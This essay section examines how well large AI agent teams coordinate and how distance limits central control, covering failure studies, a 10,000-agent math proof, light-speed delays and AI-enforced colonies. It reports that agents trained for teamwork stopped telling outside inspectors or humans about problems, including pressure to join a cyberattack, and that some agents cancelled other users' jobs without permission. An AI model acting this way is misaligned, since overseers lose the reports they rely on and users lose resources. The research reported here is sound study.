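In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues studied what goes wrong in agent teams. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that they collected more than 1,600 records of runs on seven popular systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. These fall into three categories: faults in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to its own agents' runs:

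| Category | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | ignoring the task's instructions (11.8%) |
| Coordination between agents | 32.3% | not asking about something unclear (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | approving a wrong answer (9.1%) |

*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that Cemri and colleagues, in an early version of their work, also tried clearer roles and better management, but these weren't enough to solve the problem. They concluded that better models wouldn't be enough either. They studied models that are now well out of date, but Srinivasan and colleagues found related failures in much newer ones.

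In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but they couldn't do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. With 28 cases among 100 patients, catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient.

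Programs built by teams missed far more cases than programs built by single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five Anthropic models Srinivasan and colleagues tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. Teams saved money by treating fewer people, so the gap is not simply a drop in skill. But the single agent had seen the whole problem, and the researchers took its choice as the standard a team of copies should match.

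The researchers attribute most of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it endangered patients or to try to fix it. Across all five models, a single agent's advantage was 24 percentage points, which shrank to 4 after the researchers allowed for these three behaviours. The explanation held up less well in a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. There, the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

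Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most effective approach was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's files, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. On the sepsis task, this approach brought teams back to the single agent's level with every model.

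Destefanis and Aste, by contrast, found that naming one agent as coordinator brought no reliable benefit. The results may differ because their coordinator had only a title, while the safety lead had a specific duty and the power to carry it out.

This is strong evidence that shared aims don't remove every coordination problem. No agent in these teams was ambitious or corrupt, yet the teams still neglected something that a single copy would have dealt with. But the remedy took only one agent in nine. That remedy would be harder to apply in a large domain, where no single agent could test everything the others had built.

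### One agent for each person or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one coordinator acting for everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent. In its 77 scenarios, people had to share one of four things: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes.

In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted more computing than the budget allowed. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, the team 30%, and a team that couldn't exchange messages 7%. Larger teams were more passive. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead agent to direct the others always helped. When the lead had instructions to put the most valuable jobs first, teams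 with four or eight users did better than the coordinator.

Messages didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams successfully booked urgent patients 81% of the time without messages and 70% with them. In the group orders and bookings, one person had a special request, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as teams did. Someone nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before reading it. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases, 46% succeeded with no changes and 73% succeeded when orders were blocked until the agent had read its messages.

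The coordinator has an advantage partly because it has every request in one context. This is easy with 16 people but would be impossible with 8 billion, so the results can't show that one central agent would be best for a world. They also show that poor procedures, not conflict between users, caused much of the trouble. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

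### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI used a team of AI agents a thousand times larger than those in most experiments to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The team proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, with speeds growing without limit, even when the force on the fluid is smooth. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company organized the work.

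OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could message each other. Some groups tried to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations never break down, while others tried to prove that they can. About 100 agents solved a related problem, without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It encouraged groups to try different approaches, and later used its coding tool Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the project began.

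The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes and produced about 130 billion tokens. On average, each of the 10,000 agents sent 270 messages, or about three an hour, and produced roughly 48,000 tokens per message. A group of 10,000 contains about 50 million pairs, so the vast majority of pairs can never have exchanged a direct message. OpenAI doesn't say how many agents read each message, so reading them could have taken much more computation than these figures suggest.

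The run was affordable for a large company. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The blogger Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model. The Navier–Stokes share of that would be $6.5 million.

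This is the best evidence that a very large AI team can do extremely difficult work without being overwhelmed by messages. Kim and colleagues had expected communication to crowd out reasoning beyond three or four agents, but each of their teams shared 4,800 tokens, while OpenAI's agents produced about 13 million each. The problem also suited a large team, because thousands of agents could try different ideas and only one had to work. A computer could check the final proof, so nobody had to trust the agents that found it. OpenAI reported no attempt by a smaller team on the same problem, so we can't tell how much the last 9,000 agents added.

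Software is a harder test because its parts have to fit together. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how the software company Cursor ran hundreds of agents on a single project for weeks and produced over a million lines of code. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor divided the agents into planners, workers and judges. The agents used trillions of tokens, on the order of a million for each line of code. Large AI teams can therefore handle interacting parts, but they may need a very large number of tokens to do so.

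### Stronger models and people who resist

Better models don't necessarily make better teams. In Srinivasan and colleagues' tests, Mythos Preview had the largest gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 percentage points, on the news task. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) also found that skill at a game's basic tasks didn't guarantee skill at coordinating.

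Training for teamwork may matter more. Zarov and colleagues' model, which had this training, scored 39% on a test of difficult mathematical proofs when it worked as a team of up to nine, compared with 24% alone. Two other models without the training did worse in the same kind of team than alone on 12 of 16 tests. Today's coordination costs are therefore partly due to developers mostly training models to work alone, and these costs will probably fall. A model that can hold more in its context also doesn't have to split a job into as many parts.

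As training went on, the agents also became less likely to report problems to outsiders. Zarov and colleagues put them in a simulated company where they could take control away from a human committee, and none of the 2,400 agents did so. But early in training, at least one agent in every run reported a concern to an independent inspector, and later this happened in at most 7% of runs. In another scenario, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack. They kept refusing, but the share of runs in which any agent told the humans fell from 77% to zero. The researchers suspect this happened because the training rewarded the team's results and never rewarded reporting to outsiders. Teams that coordinate with less effort could therefore be harder to supervise.

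None of these experiments involved a population that was trying to escape control. The closest case was the shared computing budget, where some models' agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Even there, the researchers submitted honest requests, and nobody hid from the system or attacked it, as rebels would. Experiments on cooperative teams can show what resources a ruler needs to run an AI staff, but they provide almost no evidence about what that staff would need to defeat people who fight back.

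## Signal delay for fast-thinking systems and for domains beyond Earth

Better training may reduce the number of messages AI agents need to send, but even the most intelligent agents can't send a message faster than light. Light travels about 300,000 km a second in empty space and about 200,000 km a second in glass fibre. A signal through fibre takes about 0.1 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth, 20,000 km away. A signal that went straight through the planet at the speed of light in empty space would still take about 0.04 seconds, so a faster link could save at most about 0.06 seconds.

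Delays in space are far longer. A signal from Earth takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits, and 4.2 years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. Quantum entanglement, which links the results of measurements on distant particles, can't be used to send a message faster than light, because measuring one particle doesn't change the odds of what someone measuring the other will see.

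### What a delay means to a faster mind

People hardly notice a delay of 0.1 seconds, but a machine might think much faster than a person. Robin Hanson told MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, that brain emulations (computer copies of human brains) would typically run at 1,000 times human speed. In Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom wrote that an artificial neuron can work a million times faster than a biological one. A mind built from such parts wouldn't necessarily think a million times faster, so that figure is best treated as a high estimate.

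The delay that a mind experiences is the actual delay multiplied by its thinking speed:

| One-way message to | Human speed | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far side of the Earth | 0.1 seconds | 100 seconds | 28 hours |
| Mars at its nearest | 3 minutes | 2 days | 6 years |
| Mars at its farthest | 22 minutes | 15 days | 42 years |
| Nearest star | 4.2 years | 4,200 years | 4.2 million years |

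In *On the potential of superfast minds*, Milan (2024) quotes Bostrom's example of a mind running at 10,000 times human speed. To that mind, a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet.

The engineer Keith Henson concluded in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* that the largest society of fast minds able to communicate properly would be much smaller than the Earth. He assumed that people in one community would want replies within two seconds, as they experience time. At a million times human speed, they would have to live within 300 metres of each other. If each mind needed a 10 cm cube of hardware and the cubes covered a sphere 300 metres across, the community could hold about 28 million. If they thought ten times faster still, the sphere would shrink to 30 metres across and the population to 280,000.

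Hanson objected in *Henson On Ems* that ease of conversation has never determined the size of a society. People shared a culture across distances that letters took weeks to cross, and the world still has many cultures even though anyone can now telephone anyone else. Fast minds might form close-knit groups of the size Henson calculated, but Hanson expected important dealings between groups too. He also doubted that most minds would run so fast, because running a mind a million times faster should cost about a million times as much.

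### How quickly things change at the other end

How long a ruler waits for a message matters less than how much changes in the meantime. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, a message to the far side of the Earth seems to take more than a day, but the farmers and factories there have only a tenth of a second to change before it arrives.

In the garrison model from the section on slow messages, the error of a central order depends only on the message time and on how fast the right garrison size changes, not on how fast the ruler thinks. In the original example, that size typically changed by about 10 soldiers a day. The next table keeps that pace in its first column, then multiplies the variance (*v* in the model) by 1,000 and by a million, as might happen if rivals also thought and acted that much faster.

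| Garrison's location | Original pace | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far side of the Earth | under 1 soldier | under 1 soldier | 15 soldiers |
| Mars at its farthest | 2 soldiers | 55 soldiers | 1,750 soldiers |
| Nearest star | 550 soldiers | 17,500 soldiers | 550,000 soldiers |

The governor in that example always wanted 100 soldiers too many. A ruler on Earth should therefore command any garrison on the planet directly, even in the fastest case. On Mars, the governor becomes the better decision-maker once events move about 3,300 times faster than in the original example, and at the nearest star the governor is always better.

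Fast thinking also eases the centre's shortage of attention. In the earlier example of 300 provinces, a ruler who reviewed one a day acted on news that was 150 days old on average. A ruler who thought 1,000 times faster could review 1,000 a day and act on news that was less than four hours old on average. One of Henson's readers argued similarly that Ferdinand Magellan's backers didn't sit idle for the three years his expedition took to sail round the world, and that a mind 1,000 times faster could manage 1,000 times as many projects while it waited.

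Short delays already matter in financial trading. Henson quotes a talk about trading firms that hollowed out buildings in Lower Manhattan to get closer to where the internet enters New York, because their programs lose trades if they are a few microseconds late. A fight between computer programs could be similar. Rebels on the far side of the Earth who thought a million times faster than people would experience the 0.2 seconds between attacking a computer system and seeing the centre's first response as more than two days. Those 0.2 seconds would be almost useless to them if they had to build weapons or drive to a power station.

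### Keeping a very large mind in step

The centre itself could be large enough for delay to matter inside it. Anders Sandberg examines this in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, where a "Jupiter brain" is a hypothetical computer the size of a planet.

Sandberg compares the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time its parts take to complete one step of processing. In a human brain and in a microchip, the two are roughly similar. To keep them equal, a system whose signals travel at light speed can have a radius of at most:

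radius = light speed × time per step ÷ 2

With steps of a billionth of a second, the limit is 15 cm. A system the size of the Earth could take only about 25 steps a second if all of it had to stay synchronized, though its individual processors could be millions of times faster.

Heat also pushes large computers towards slower speeds. For one type of processor, Sandberg calculates that a solid sphere cooled only by radiation from its surface could have a radius of 470 metres. Slowing the processors to 3% of full speed would cut the heat from each cubic metre to a thousandth and allow a radius of 470 km. The larger machine would do about 30 million times as much computing. But it would be less unified, because it would be 1,000 times as wide while the largest part that could stay in step would be only about 32 times as wide.

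None of this rules out very large systems. Sandberg suggests dividing them into parts that each stay synchronized internally and exchange messages more slowly with the rest. The system could then respond to the outside world at a convenient pace, even if that world seemed frozen to its fastest members. Governments work in a similar way, with local offices handling urgent matters and the centre handling slower ones. A ruler with a mind divided like this would again have to delegate, but within that mind, and its parts needn't have conflicting aims as human officials do.

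### Colonies that the centre can't catch

The solar system is small enough to govern by message, at least when events move at a human pace. A radio signal from Earth takes about four hours to reach Neptune, about as long as some early telegrams took from London to Bombay. But with present rockets, troops would need months to reach Mars, as British troops once did to reach India by sail.

*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) describes a period early in interstellar colonization when the home system could still enforce its rules because its technology and economy would be growing quickly. If unauthorized colonists left at 10% of light speed, and 50 years later the home system launched ships that were twice as fast, those ships would catch the colonists after another 50 years, 10 light-years from home.

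Once technology stops improving, everyone has equally fast ships, and a fleet that leaves later never catches up. Messages also take longer if the colonists keep moving. If a frontier is 100 light-years away and moving outwards at half the speed of light, an order and its reply take 200 years each, or 400 in total. At 90% of light speed, the total is 2,000 years. Hanson adds that targets can easily dodge distant weapons by moving unpredictably. Threats and rewards from the centre would then have little effect on the frontier.

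In Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), colonists compete to expand, and the limit on travel speed allows selection to shape their behaviour. Those who spend resources on anything except moving outwards fall behind, leaving the fastest expanders at the frontier. The 2008 version depends on many assumptions, including a million years of colonization without interference from aliens. Hanson claimed only a chance of at least 5% that these assumptions would together apply well to at least 5% of our descendants.

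A central government that foresaw this might prefer to have no distant colonies. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson argues that a world government could come to rely on controlling population growth, economic competition and changes in values. A single colony that escaped and kept expanding could undo this control. If each colony independently had a 99% chance of staying under control, the chance of keeping all of them would be 37% for 100 colonies and almost zero for 1,000. Hanson therefore expects strong governments to be tempted to ban colonization beyond a manageable distance. In that case, the cost of control would limit the domain's size by leading the ruler to stop expanding, even though ships could go farther.

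### Would separated settlements fight?

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space would make humanity less safe. According to Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?*, he expects space settlements to live in anarchy, with no higher authority to resolve their disputes, in an "extremely offense dominant" system where attack is easier than defence. Perkovich (2022), a review of the book, also quotes his warning that fighting in Earth's orbit would be like fighting in the "utility room" of a crowded apartment building, because the Earth's communications depend on satellites there.

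Émile P. Torres, who then wrote as Phil Torres, made a related argument in Nautilus in 2018. Settlers on different worlds would gradually become different species as evolution and technology altered their bodies and minds. They would also develop their own languages, religions and governments. Unable to understand one another, they would arm themselves out of fear, and their neighbours would see this as preparation for an attack.

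On Earth, a government can break this cycle by policing both sides. Torres doubts that any government could do so between stars. A signal takes about 20 years to reach the star Gliese 581. A ship travelling at a quarter of light speed would take about 82 years, and news of its arrival would take another 20 to get back. Deterrence might also fail, because a victim with a huge number of neighbours might not know which one had attacked, and a single successful attack with a powerful enough weapon could destroy a civilization.

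Torres's claim that policing would be slow follows directly from the speed of light. The claim that war would follow is much less certain, because distance also slows attackers. *Critique of A City on Mars*, published by the National Space Society, which promotes settlement, argues that spreading out would make the rapid destruction of all life less likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a direct reply to Torres, calls the picture of a war of all against all "largely flawed and unpersuasive."

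How much warning a colony would have of an attack depends on how fast the weapons travel. If Gliese 581's settlers saw an attack leave Earth at a quarter of light speed, they would have about 61 years to prepare. At 99% of light speed, they would have about 75 days, and a laser beam would give no warning. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed colony could repel an invasion for much less than the invasion would cost, but that weapons able to destroy the colony from a distance might be affordable. If so, a central power could threaten to destroy its colonies without being able to occupy them, much as the United States could bomb Iran without controlling it.

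### Sending fixed aims instead of orders

A centre doesn't need to command distant agents if they already share its aims. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could make this possible on a scale no human ruler has managed. A founder could store a detailed set of aims, or a whole mind able to interpret them, and send an exact copy with every expedition. Digital error correction, which compares redundant copies and repairs any differences, could preserve the information for millions or billions of years. If two colonies later met and disagreed about methods, they could settle the matter by a procedure both had carried from the start.

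This is a strong reply to the claim that light speed alone must break up a large domain. As with Dai's AI workers, the ruler could safely leave local decisions to agents that share its aims, even agents as far away as the nearest star. The result could come close to a singleton spread over many stars, even though no part could command the rest in time.

The reply depends on someone being able to give an AI the intended aims. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, but they expect it to be possible with enough time and effort. They also argue that a long-lived institution is feasible, not that it is likely. They assume the institution starts with uncontested military and economic power, and they make an exception for aliens, who might already be stronger when it met them.

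The reply also assumes that the copies' aims won't drift as they gain experience, and error correction can't prevent such drift. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that each colony could regularly reset its AIs, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and start up fresh copies of the original mind to judge difficult cases. A colony could also have several copies judge a case and decide by majority vote. If each of nine judges had an independent 1% chance of having drifted, the chance that most of them had would be about one in 80 million. But if the same discovery misled all nine in the same way, voting wouldn't help. An institution that was very afraid of drift could forbid the research that might cause it, but this would halt progress in philosophy or even technology.

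On Earth, a central authority could interpret an institution's aims for everyone and check that its agents followed that interpretation. Finnveden and colleagues speculate that an institution with very complicated aims would favour this arrangement, because separate interpreters seem more likely to diverge and perhaps conflict. Between stars, signals take too long for such checks to be practical for anything urgent, so the copies have to get far more right on their own.

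Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a narrower version. Every probe that left the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI that would stay more powerful than anyone in the new colony. The AI would enforce a short list of rules, such as bans on seizing other colonies' resources and on creating astronomical amounts of suffering, and would let no further probe leave without a copy of itself. The colonists could otherwise govern themselves. The AI has to be there in advance because punishment from another galaxy might arrive millions of years too late.

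Forethought concedes that a bug shared by every copy could be disastrous. Using several different designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one was flawed. A repair sent from Earth would take 20 years to reach Gliese 581, and rebels there who thought 1,000 times faster than people would have the equivalent of 20,000 years to exploit the flaw. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the AIs would enforce only the agreed rules.

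The founders would also have to decide whether later generations could change those rules. Forethought wants the AIs to accept updates from legitimate authorities, but an enemy could try to forge updates or take over the authority that sends them. If the AIs refused all updates, the founders' mistakes would be permanent. Even with updates, a colony 1,000 light-years away would keep enforcing a rule for 1,000 years after Earth had abandoned it.
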